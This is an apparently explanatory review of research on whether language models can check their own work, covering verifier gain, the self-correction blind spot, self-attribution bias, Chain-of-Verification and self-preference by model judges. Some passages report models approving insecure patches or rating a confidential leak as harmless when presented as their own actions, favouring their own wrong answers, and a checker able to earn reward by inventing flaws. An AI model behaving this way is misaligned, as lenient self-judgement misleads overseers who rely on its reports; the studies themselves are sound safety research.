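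Tie and colleagues also counted repairs and damage separately. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet right and wrong answers from several models and had it apply Chain-of-Verification, a method in which the model poses and answers questions that test a draft. It repaired 41% of the wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of the right ones. Even a low damage rate can cancel out the repairs when a model is usually right, because it has many more answers to spoil than to repair. Claude's own first answers on HotpotQA were right 88% of the time. If its repair and damage rates on HotpotQA held for those answers, it would repair about six out of 100 and spoil about six. On AQUA, a set of algebra problems, the two numbers would also be almost equal. On GPQA, where Claude started at 32%, it would repair about 21 answers and spoil about three.

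This arithmetic partly reconciles CorrectBench's results with those of Huang and colleagues, whose GPT-4 began at 95.5% on GSM8K and so had few errors to correct. It also fits CorrectBench's finding that models trained in long reasoning gained only marginally from further correction and took longer to answer. Tie and colleagues describe a plain instruction to reason step by step as a competitive alternative that takes less computation, although in their own averages it did worse than asking the question alone on five of the seven tests.

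### Thirty-seven models as their own checkers and each other's

Self-correction experiments combine the check with the revision that follows it, so a poor result could come from either. Lu and colleagues, who introduced verifier gain, tested the check alone on 37 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 lines, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They treated base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions or to reason, as separate families. Each checker received a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned about them and ended with "correct" or "incorrect".

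Three of the nine benchmarks were artificial: Sudoku, matrix multiplication, and 3SAT, in which the solver looks for true or false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. GSM8K and AIME, a competition for secondary-school students, tested mathematics. The other four were commonsense questions, GPQA, and the science and social-science parts of MMLU.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from a checker in the same family, and most from one in a different family. Better problem-solvers were more accurate checkers overall, and larger models rejected fewer correct answers. But as models got better at solving problems, they became more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

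To find out why, the team represented the content of each solution as a list of numbers and measured how closely the lists from two models matched. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. When the two models came from different families, the gain fell as similarity rose. This part of the study used 12 models and left out self-checking, which would have supplied only one data point per model. It therefore supports a guess about self-checking, the extreme case of similarity, but does not test it.

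The comparison between families has a weakness, because a filter helps more when the generator is often wrong. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong generator, while the other families it checks include weaker models that make more errors. This difference may explain some of the advantage of cross-family checking for the best models. The higher rate of false acceptance is better evidence of a real problem, although a strong generator's errors may be harder for any checker to detect.

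#### Which tasks gained

In all three arrangements, gains were larger on Sudoku, 3SAT, GSM8K and AIME than on the commonsense, GPQA and MMLU questions, though the gains from self-checking were small throughout. Lu and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on the second group to the fact that checking such an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it.

The researchers also classed matrix multiplication as harder to check, because they saw no shortcut for checking a product. Freivalds' algorithm provides one by multiplying both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector and comparing the results, which is much quicker than repeating the multiplication. A model that repeats the multiplication anyway gets no benefit from the algorithm, so whether checking is easier depends partly on the checker's method.

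Models checked answers more accurately on easier tasks, but across tasks, the gain from self-checking had essentially no relation to how often the models solved the problems. When a different model did the checking, whether from the same family or another, the gain was larger on easier tasks.

#### Models that already check as they go

Self-checking helped least in the two strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. Lu and colleagues suspected that these models were already checking their work while solving the problem. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's. The phrases appeared in only 1–2% of outputs from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which gained more from a separate check. If a model has already corrected the errors it can notice, it will find few more in a second pass.

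That explanation is plausible but unproved. The search counted phrases, not successful checks, and the four families differ in many other respects. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, cite analyses in which most such passages were "fake" verification that hardly affected the final answer. If that is also true here, the phrases would show only that a model has learned to write as if it were checking, and the small gain from another pass would need a different explanation.

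A comparison within the two Qwen lines links the pattern to post-training, which raised solving accuracy by 8% for Qwen2.5 and 35% for Qwen3. Post-training also made the models accept more of their own wrong answers and reduced the gain from self-checking, but it made them more useful as checkers for other model families. Lu and colleagues therefore advise against using a strong reasoning model as its own checker. Their evidence covers only open models of up to 72 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how the much larger commercial models of 2026 would behave. The evidence also contradicts one extrapolation from Song and colleagues, who found that the gap, relative to the room left for improvement, grew with the computing power used to pretrain a base model.

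### A model's verdict as a measure of confidence

A pipeline can also use a self-check to decide which answers to give and which to withhold. This only requires the self-check to rank correct answers above wrong ones. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested this use on two sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. A program first chose the option whose words had the highest average probability under the model. The same model then judged that answer true or false, and the probability it gave to "true" became the confidence score.

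Such a score is worth an extra call only if it beats scores that come free with the answer. Phalod compared it with the average probability of the chosen option's words and with the total probability of all its words together. These are the AUROC values, where 0.5 is no better than chance:

| | Average probability | Model's own verdict | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen-7B | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
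| ARC-Challenge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen-7B | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA, TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

(The last column refers to the answers that the total probability would itself choose, so its comparison with the other two is approximate.)

On science questions, if a pipeline tolerates errors in 10% of the answers it gives, ranking answers by Qwen-7B's own verdict lets it answer 46% of the questions. Ranking by total probability lets it answer 33%, and ranking by average probability less than 1%. Some of the verdict's success is probably due to the crude way the program picked the answers, which left errors that the model could spot once it read the question and answer together.

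On TruthfulQA, the free score did better than the verdict even for Qwen-7B. TinyLlama was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Phalod suggests that a model may detect an error in its reasoning but not a false claim that it treats as true, but warns that the two tests differ in too many ways to establish this. The wording of the check also mattered. On TruthfulQA, changing the prompt took Qwen-1.5B's self-check from slightly better than the average-probability score to much worse. All five models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and none had to write its own answer.

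### What training changes

All of this evidence concerns models that were not specifically trained to check answers. Their makers had mostly rewarded them for producing good ones. Chen and colleagues asked whether models that get better at solving problems also get better at checking solutions. They took three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and trained one copy of each to solve mathematics problems and another to check its own solutions.

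The checking copy was trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. At each training step, the model wrote several solutions to a problem, and a program compared their final answers with a reference answer. The model then judged a selection of its solutions, half right and half wrong, and earned a reward for each correct judgement but none for solving the problem.

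Afterwards the team had all the models judge solutions from another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. These are the percentages of correct verdicts:

| | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 46 | 46 | 62 |
| 3 billion | 60 | 55 | 66 |
| 7 billion | 64 | 69 | 70 |

For the two smaller models, training in solving either had no effect on checking or made it worse. But for the largest model, it improved checking almost as much as training in checking did.

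More surprisingly, models trained only to check solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, averaged over six mathematics tests: 22% against 20% for the smallest models, and 38% against 39% for the largest. The largest checking model used only about a quarter as much text. Chen and colleagues think it had learned to check when needed and leave out fake checks. When they gave models the opening steps of a solution with planted mistakes, those trained to check recovered more often, which supports this explanation.

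Their verdicts also became useful in practice. Before training, the smallest model's verdicts on its own solutions did not meaningfully improve a majority vote, and on one test they lowered its score by 3.6 points. After training, they raised the score by 1.2 points on one 500-problem test and by 1.4 points on another. These gains are small, and the study covers only mathematics and small models.

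So self-checks fail partly because models lack practice at checking, and training can supply that practice. The trained checker works without reference answers, but its training relied on them to identify, from outside the model, which of its solutions were wrong. Chen and colleagues also threw out every problem on which all of the model's attempts had failed, since such problems tend to exceed its abilities. That is sensible for efficient training, but a same-model check is most suspect on those problems.

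### A mathematics system that checks its own proofs

Proofs are harder to check than final answers, because no program can determine whether an ordinary written proof is valid by comparing it with a reference. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model both writes and checks such proofs. The researchers had observed that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws. They thought such models had no useful gap between generation and verification for written proofs, and they set out to create one.

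The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and had experts score a sample: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. They then trained a checker to write reviews that listed a proof's problems and predicted the expert's score. For a flawed proof, however, the checker could earn full reward by predicting the right score and inventing a flaw. The researchers therefore trained a second checker, also on expert scores, to judge whether the problems in a review were real and justified its score. When that judgement became part of the first checker's reward, the second checker's average mark for the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before.

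The next step was to train the proof writer, which had to follow every proof with a review of it. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the honesty and quality of the review. If a proof is fatally flawed, a writer that accurately says so earns 0.24, while one that calls the proof perfect earns nothing. A correct proof with an accurate review earns the full 1. The writer therefore does best by fixing the problems it finds before it finishes and admitting any it cannot fix.

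As the writer improved, its errors became subtler and the checker began to miss them. To improve the checker, Shao and colleagues produced new training material by spending more computation on each proof. They ran many reviews of each proof, then used further model calls to vote on whether each reported flaw was real. If the votes upheld enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If the votes confirmed no flaws, it received a 1. All other proofs were sent to experts or discarded. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human marking entirely, and spot checks showed that its scores agreed well with expert judgement.

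For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs using the reviews, for up to 16 rounds, and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 reviews. Human experts marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, where the best human score was 90.

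The scores do not separate the effect of checking from the effect of making so many attempts. Still, a majority vote could not have replaced the checks, because proofs do not share a short final answer to vote on. The requirement of 64 clean reviews also suggests that the checker rarely objected to sound proofs. If it did so 5% of the time, a sound proof would pass 64 independent reviews in only about 4% of cases. Repeated review also helps catch errors. If each review has a 5% chance of noticing a flaw, at least one of 64 independent reviews will notice it 96% of the time, though no number of reviews will catch a flaw that the model never notices.

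Before the writer had learned to review its own proofs, the team asked it to write and assess a proof in a single output. It tended to call the proof correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws. This suggests that skill was not the only thing missing, because each writer had started as a copy of the trained checker. Further training on proofs alone may have weakened or erased the skill, or the model may have kept it but used it less well on a proof it had just written in the same context.

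## Hiding who wrote the work: checking in a fresh context

If the proof writer in *DeepSeekMath-V2* could still check proofs but judged its own too leniently, it violated the second premise, that a checker judges work the same way regardless of who wrote it.

A model can be biased in two ways. It may judge the same text differently depending on where the text appears in the conversation, or it may favour its own style when comparing texts. Designers can address the first bias without using another model, because they decide what goes into the checker's context.

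### Four levels of separation

Chat models process a conversation as a transcript, with markers that divide it into the user's turns and the assistant's turns. The model writes the assistant's turns. But a program can also copy a text that the model wrote into the user's turn of a new call, and the markers then present it as something the user supplied. This gives four ways to have a model check its own output:

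| | What the checker has in its context | Where the output appears |
|---|---|---|
| Same reply | The task and everything written so far | In the turn the model is still writing |
| Later turn | The whole conversation | In an earlier assistant turn |
| New call with the task | The task and the output | In the user's turn |
| New call with only the output | The output | In the user's turn |

Both kinds of new call give the checker a fresh context. Most steps down the table change several things at once. In a later turn, the model has finished its reply and someone has asked it to check the work. A new call also changes the label on the output and removes the reasoning that led to it. If a fresh check does better, the cause could be the label, the missing reasoning or the shorter context.

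### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested models on the same mistake in two places. In one version, a program inserted the mistake, such as 1 + 1 = 3, into the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. In the other, the mistake was in the user's message and the model began a new reply. If a model corrects the mistake in the user's message but not in its own reply, lack of knowledge cannot explain the failure.

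Tsui tested 14 open models, none of which reason at length before answering, on three sets of mistakes. The simplest set had 286 trivial questions about sums, number sizes and alphabetical order. Another had 1,313 school mathematics solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a reasoning error, and the last had 448 solutions containing errors that language models had made themselves.

The *self-correction blind spot* compares how often a model reaches the right answer in the two versions:

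blind spot = 1 − (success with the error in its own reply) / (success with the error in the user's message)

Tsui tested Claude Sonnet 4 separately. The model got 99.7% of the trivial questions right when the error was the user's and 42.7% when the error was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot on that set was 57% (1 − 0.427/0.997). The average for the 14 open models over all three sets was 64.5%.

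A model can have a high blind spot and still miss most errors that appear to be someone else's. Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 2% of real model errors when they appeared in its own reply and from 18% when they appeared in the user's message, which gives a blind spot of 89%.

Tsui then added the single word "Wait" after the mistake in the model's reply. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table gives the average percentage of right final answers:

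| | Error in own reply | Error in own reply, then "Wait" | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 50 | 96 | 91 |
| School mathematics | 18 | 80 | 88 |
| Real model errors | 20 | 50 | 62 |

"But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could apparently correct many of these errors but did not start doing so unprompted. However, every item in the benchmark contains an error, so these scores do not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. That risk is real, since when Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to review an answer, it spoiled more answers than it corrected.

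Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Developers usually fine-tune chat models on polished answers, and in four widely used collections of such answers, the typical example contained no correction words. In two collections of text from reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, the model's blind spot fell by 76%. A little of that drop came from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors on two of the three test sets. But its success at correcting trivial errors in its own reply rose from 14% to 62%.

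The 64.5% average does not carry over to reasoning models, which had small or even negative blind spots, or to the mistakes models make naturally. Tsui collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and moved those errors into the user's message. The models then corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors the models knew enough to catch, though some corrections may only reflect luck on a second attempt. These low rates suggest that a fresh context leaves most of a small model's mistakes uncorrected.

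#### Why position might matter

At each step, a model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers. Tsui recorded these numbers at the last word of an error, once with the error in the model's reply and once with it in the user's message, and averaged the differences. He then subtracted this average while Llama-3.1-8B processed an error in its own reply, which shifted the model towards the state it would have been in if the user had made the error. On school mathematics, this raised its success rate from 2% to 26%, while subtracting random numbers of the same overall size left it at 2%. The model's internal record of whose turn it is therefore appears to affect whether it corrects an error. "Wait" barely changed that record, so it must work in some other way.

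In Tsui's design, an error in the user's message always comes with both a user label and a new turn, so the design can't separate their effects. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) found that a correcting instruction could redirect a model's reasoning when it arrived as a new user turn, but did not do so reliably when a program inserted the same words into the model's own reply. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) also argues that the role attached to the text matters most and that the word "Wait" is incidental. Both papers give a designer a reason to end the model's reply before asking for a check.

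Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation for the blind spot. An error disturbs the model's internal state, and each later step passes the disturbance on. They represent each step as a matrix, multiply the matrices and calculate the product's spectral radius ρ, the size of its largest eigenvalue. If ρ is below 1, applying the product repeatedly makes a disturbance fade. According to their theorem, the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1. They report ρ values of 1.22 and 1.31 for two ordinary chat models with blind spots above 60%, and 0.74 and 0.81 for two reasoning models with blind spots below 10%.

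The theory has serious problems. It treats an error in the user's message as fixed text and an error in the model's reply as a disturbance to the internal state, but Tsui inserted both errors as fixed text. Its account of "Wait" also conflicts with its theorem, under which a correction word works if its strength exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). Petrova and Vejsiu predict a blind spot only when ρ is 1 or more, but the threshold is then zero or negative, so any word should work, and they themselves call the threshold vacuous in that range. To reproduce the effect of "Wait", they set ρ to 0.95, where their theorem predicts no blind spot to remove. Tsui's intervention on the model's internal state is better evidence, although it covers only two small models.

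### Self-attribution bias

Checking a reply is somewhat different from continuing one that contains a mistake. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models for an explicit rating and varied only how the conversation presented the work. They define *self-attribution bias* as a model's tendency to rate the same action as more correct or less risky when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

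In their code-correctness test, models wrote patches for SWE-bench, a collection of reported problems from real software projects, and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The projects' own tests determined which patches worked. The team compared three of the four levels of separation:

| Where the model rated its patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New call, with the problem and the patch in the user's turn | 0.99 |
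| Later turn, with the patch in an earlier assistant turn | 0.92 |
| Same reply, straight after writing the patch | 0.89 |

Given a random working patch and a random failing one, the model ranks them wrongly about 1% of the time in a new call, 8% in a later turn and 11% in the same reply. The ranking is worse outside a new call because self-attribution raises some ratings more than others. When GPT-5 rated its own code, the scores of failing patches rose more than those of working ones. A developer could offset a uniform rise with a higher threshold, but that wouldn't correct the ranking. The new call's AUROC of 0.99 is very high for a model that reads code without running it, so the drop may be a different size on other collections of patches.

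The bias also affected judgements of risk. Khullar and colleagues planted code comments asking for insecure changes, and kept the patches in which the model had complied. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new call, but 0 when the conversation presented the leak as its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

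The team found the bias in all ten models it tested, though not in every task. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce it. So reasoning models can correct themselves while working on an answer, but may still be too lenient on it once they have finished.

#### Why ordinary tests hide it

Developers often test a checker on a fixed collection of examples that other models or people wrote. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-reply and later-turn formats. When it rated its own patches, its AUROC fell to 0.92 or 0.89, depending on the format. A follow-up question is easier to program than a new call, and it can be cheaper because the computer can reuse its earlier work on the conversation. But a developer who saw only the results for GPT-5's patches would wrongly conclude that a follow-up question also works as well as a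 new call.

This comparison changes both the checker and the author of the patch, so it doesn't show on its own that authorship causes the bias. Khullar and colleagues also compared many pairs of models and found the bias mostly where a model rated its own work. The pattern was weaker outside coding. In scenarios where a model operates a computer, some models rated actions written by another author as less risky when those actions appeared in the assistant's turn.

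#### Telling the checker who wrote the work

If self-checking goes wrong because the model knows it wrote the work, telling a model that it is the author should be enough to cause the problem. Khullar and colleagues tested this in new calls, telling the checker that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. What the checker was told made little difference, and the average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

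Other experiments found that such statements can matter. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model tended to stick to an earlier answer it could see, but this tendency almost disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) gave models a position on a moral question and attributed it to different sources. GPT-4o adopted the position 90% of the time when the prompt presented it as the model's own past judgement, and 29% of the time when the prompt presented it as a third party's suggestion. Five newer models showed a much smaller difference. These tests asked a model to settle on an answer or a position, which may seem to call for consistency with an earlier choice in a way that rating a patch does not.

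The reasoning that comes with an answer may have its own effect. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a model given a short note naming the correct answer fixed 80% of its wrong answers when its earlier turn was absent, but only 23% when a program replayed its reasoning and answer as its previous turn. Replayed reasoning also protected correct answers from bad advice, and most of that protection did not depend on the model having written the text. Khullar and colleagues mostly replayed finished patches without the reasoning behind them, which may be why another author's patch influenced the checker so little.

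The result also matters for critics whose remarks go back into the original conversation. When the note gave a true reason for the correct answer, it fixed 71% of the wrong answers, even with the earlier reasoning still in context. A bare "this is wrong" is much less likely to change the generator's answer.

### Cross-Context Review: a second look in a new session

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether a fresh context helps with longer pieces of work. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Five errors were then planted in each piece, 150 in all: a false fact, a contradiction, a mismatch with the setting in which people would use the piece, a passage that readers could misunderstand, and an omission.

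The same model reviewed every piece in four ways, three times each. A program matched its findings to the planted errors by location and shared keywords. In the results below, precision is the share of findings that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. *F1* combines the two and is low if either is low. All figures are percentages.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
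|---|---|---|---|
| New session, only the output | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| New session, the request and the output | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, one review | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Same session, second review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

The fresh review of the output alone clearly beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). It did not clearly beat a single self-review (p = 0.26) or a fresh review that included the request (p = 0.057).

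The first version of the paper reported a clear win over all three. While reusing the records, Song found that 92% of the error descriptions in the third run of the single self-review appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song could not confirm that they were unedited model output and excluded the run. It was the weakest of the three runs, so leaving it out raised the average F1 of a single self-review from 24.5 to 27.1. The other runs also lack raw model output, so nobody can fully verify them either.

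Song also tested only the first run, which was the only one where the fresh review scored highest. The review's F1 was 37.2 in the first run, 25.0 in the second and 23.7 in the third, so it varied more between runs than any of the averages in the table differ from each other.

Even the clear result has other possible explanations. The model reviewed in Korean when it stayed in the original session and in English when it started a new one. English may have helped its reasoning, but the program looked for keywords in Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have missed valid findings in English. In the second review, the model could also see its first review, so it may have left out problems it had already reported.

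Song's experiment may understate the value of a fresh session. Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias mainly when models judged their own mistakes, but the errors in Song's experiment were planted. A model reviewing its own tutorial may be willing to criticise a sentence it did not write. For a developer who wants another review, a new session is still the better choice because it takes little effort and did at least as well on average, though Song's results don't show that it beats the first review.

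### Chain-of-Verification: hiding the draft as well

Even in a fresh context, a checker that reads a wrong answer may simply repeat it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, therefore took the draft away while the model checked its facts. Their method has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. With the draft in view, it writes questions that test the draft's claims.
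3. It answers the questions.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a final version.

Suppose the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. The model generates the question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", answers "Chicago", and removes her name.

The versions of the method differ mainly in the third step. In the *joint* version, one call writes the questions and answers them with the draft still in its context. In the *two-step* version, a separate call receives only the questions. The *factored* version gives every question a call of its own, so that the answers can't influence each other either. The team tested all three with Llama 65B on two kinds of list, one of people by profession and birthplace and a harder one drawn from Wikipedia categories. These are the percentages of listed items that were correct:

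| | People by birthplace | Wikipedia categories |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17 | 12 |
| Joint: draft in view | 29 | 15 |
| Two-step: draft hidden | 36 | 21 |
| Factored: draft hidden, separate calls | 32 | 22 |

When the task was to list people by birthplace, most of the improvement came from asking verification questions, and hiding the draft added a few more points. Hiding the draft accounted for a larger share of the gain on the category lists. On the birthplace lists, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the average number of correct names from 0.59 to 0.38.

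The comparison step can also go wrong, as an example in the paper unintentionally shows. The draft includes the American annexation of Texas in 1845, and the check question is when Texas seceded from Mexico. The answer is 1836, and Dhuliawala and colleagues say the model should detect an inconsistency. But both dates are right because they belong to different events, so a checker that followed this example would reject a true statement.

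Hiding the draft prevents copying, but the answers still come from the same model's memory. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data the method may confirm wrong answers, especially in specialised fields.

#### A test on newer models

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested the idea as a filter for reasoning problems, using eight open models and six sets of questions on mathematics, science and common sense. In the ordinary check, a model judged its solution with the whole solution in view. In the fresh-context check, it wrote up to five questions about the solution, answered each in a separate call that contained the problem but not the solution, and then judged the solution against those answers.

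The benefit was small. Over all models, the check flagged 59% of wrong solutions, up from 55%, and still accepted 89% of correct ones. For a generator that is right half the time, the verifier gain would rise from about 16 points to 18.

The average conceals large differences between models. Youden's *J*, the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate, works out as follows:

| | Solution in view | Questions answered without it |
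|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Llama 8B | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Llama 70B | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The two models that improved most hardly ever flagged errors when they could see the solution. Qwen 14B flagged only 21% of its wrong solutions in the ordinary check and 52% after answering the questions. Llama 3B had the opposite problem, rejecting 57% of its correct solutions in the ordinary check and 24% after answering the questions. The two GPT-OSS models were already much better checkers than the rest and barely improved.

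The comparison also changes more than what the model can see, because the model does extra work on the problem when it writes and answers questions. When Samanta and colleagues used the question-based check in a full correction loop, GPT-OSS 120B generated about 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem for verification alone, compared with about 500 for its first solution. It is hard to see what a strong checker would gain for the added expense.

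### What a checker loses without the instructions

Hiding the origin of a piece can also hide what it was for. Suppose a user asks for a contract summary that covers the termination clause. A summary that omits the clause may still read well and be accurate. A checker given only the summary cannot detect that anything is missing. If it is also given the contract, it could detect the omission, but not that the user had asked for the clause.

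Omissions are therefore the hard case for a check without instructions, though Song's experiment did not show this. The fresh review found 19% of the planted omissions when it had only the output and 13% when it also had the request. The single self-review, which had the whole conversation, found 20%. Each kind of fresh review had only 90 chances to find an omission, so the difference between 19% and 13% is about five findings. The test may also have been easier for the uninformed reviewer than real work would be. Any knowledgeable reader can notice that a tutorial skips an important step, but only someone who has the request can notice that an item the user specifically wanted is missing.

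The results for errors of fit with the setting are weak evidence that context has some value. Reviews in the original session found 18% and 16% of these errors, while fresh reviews found 13% without the request and 9% with it. Song did not test this difference for significance. If the difference is real, the useful information was somewhere in the conversation other than the request.

There is little evidence that a designer has to withhold the task to get an impartial check. In the code test by Khullar and colleagues, the new call included the description of the software problem, and its AUROC was still 0.99. The pipeline can supply the request and any source documents in the user's turn, and leave out the generator's reasoning and its earlier opinions of the work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that unnecessary context made checks worse, but a checker needs the requirements to judge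 whether the output meets them.

The checker also needs instructions on what to look for. Chain-of-Verification takes its questions from the claims in the draft, so its questions will rarely cover anything the draft leaves out. One call could instead write questions from the request alone, such as whether the summary covers termination, and another call could answer them from the summary. None of these studies tested that arrangement, but in *Critical or Compliant?* a list of error types in the prompt made models much better at finding omissions.

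Long conversations make this harder, because requirements change along the way. If the user drops a feature halfway through, a checker that has only the original request will reject correct work for lacking that feature. Passing on the whole conversation would solve that problem but bring back the reasoning that the fresh context was meant to exclude. The pipeline could ask the generator for a list of the current requirements, but a generator that omitted the termination clause from the summary may well omit it from the list too. Copying all of the user's messages, without the model's replies, avoids that risk, though some messages will make little sense on their own.

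## Whether model judges favour their own output

A fresh context removes the label that identifies a text as the model's own, but it doesn't change the text. A model that reads its own summary in the user's turn may still rate it above a better one, perhaps because it can recognise its own writing or because the summary has the qualities it rates highly.

### What counts as self-preference

*Self-preference* means favouring one's own output over another author's output of equal or better quality. Suppose a judge gives its own answer 8 out of 10 and a rival's answer 7. If reliable outside markers would give the two answers 6 and 5, the judge is lenient but has ranked them correctly. If the markers would give 6 and 7, the judge shows self-preference, because it has added two points to its own answer and none to the rival's.

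A judge that writes better answers than its rivals should often choose its own, so a high rate of doing so is not enough to show bias. Self-preference also differs from self-attribution bias, in which a model's rating of a single text depends on whom the conversation presents as its author. Self-preference can appear in a new call where neither text is labelled with its author.

### The summarisation experiments

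*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examines whether models favour their own texts because they recognise them. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised news articles from two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also include human-written summaries. Each model was then shown its own summary beside one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote either. In one test it had to pick the better summary, and in another it had to pick its own.

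The team averaged the probability that the model gave to each choice over both orders of presentation. Order mattered a great deal for the weaker models. Llama 2 reversed its preference 89% of the time when the summaries were swapped, compared with 25% for GPT-4.

GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Human readers preferred those summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, but GPT-4 favoured them more strongly. The quality of the summaries therefore explains only part of GPT-4's preference for them.

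To vary how well the models recognised their own writing, the team trained copies of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick their own summary from a pair. With 500 training articles, accuracy rose above 90%. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with accuracy, and training on one collection of articles had the same effect on the other. Better writing did not explain the rise, because judges slightly preferred the summaries the models had written before training. Copies trained on unrelated properties, such as length and number of vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition and self-preference.

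Panickssery and colleagues took this as evidence that recognition causes self-preference, but said that the correlation alone does not prove it. Another possibility is that a model trained to choose its own summary simply keeps choosing it when the question changes, because the training and the preference test both asked for a choice between two summaries.

On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured whichever summary named them as its author, even when the names had been swapped. Swapping the names made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, and Llama 2 showed no clear effect on either dataset.

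### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

News summaries have no answer key, so *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions from MMLU and short programming tasks. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who trained models to check their own solutions.) Each of eleven models compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models.

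When exactly one of the two answers is correct, a judge that chooses its own shows *legitimate* self-preference if that answer is correct and *harmful* self-preference if it is wrong. On the mathematics problems, 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's choices in its own favour were legitimate. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was correct, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because they have different denominators. Suppose a judge's own answer is correct in 90 of 100 comparisons, and the judge chooses it in 88 of those and in 8 of the other 10. Of its 96 choices for itself, 92% are legitimate, but it also chose its own answer in 80% of the comparisons where that answer was wrong. In Chen and colleagues' tests, stronger models made fewer mistakes but tended to favour those mistakes more often.

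### Another model's wrong answer as a control

Even if a judge often chooses its own wrong answers, this does not establish that authorship affects its choices. A judge picking at random between two answers would choose its own wrong one half the time, and a model that has just got a question wrong may be close to guessing when it judges other answers to that question.

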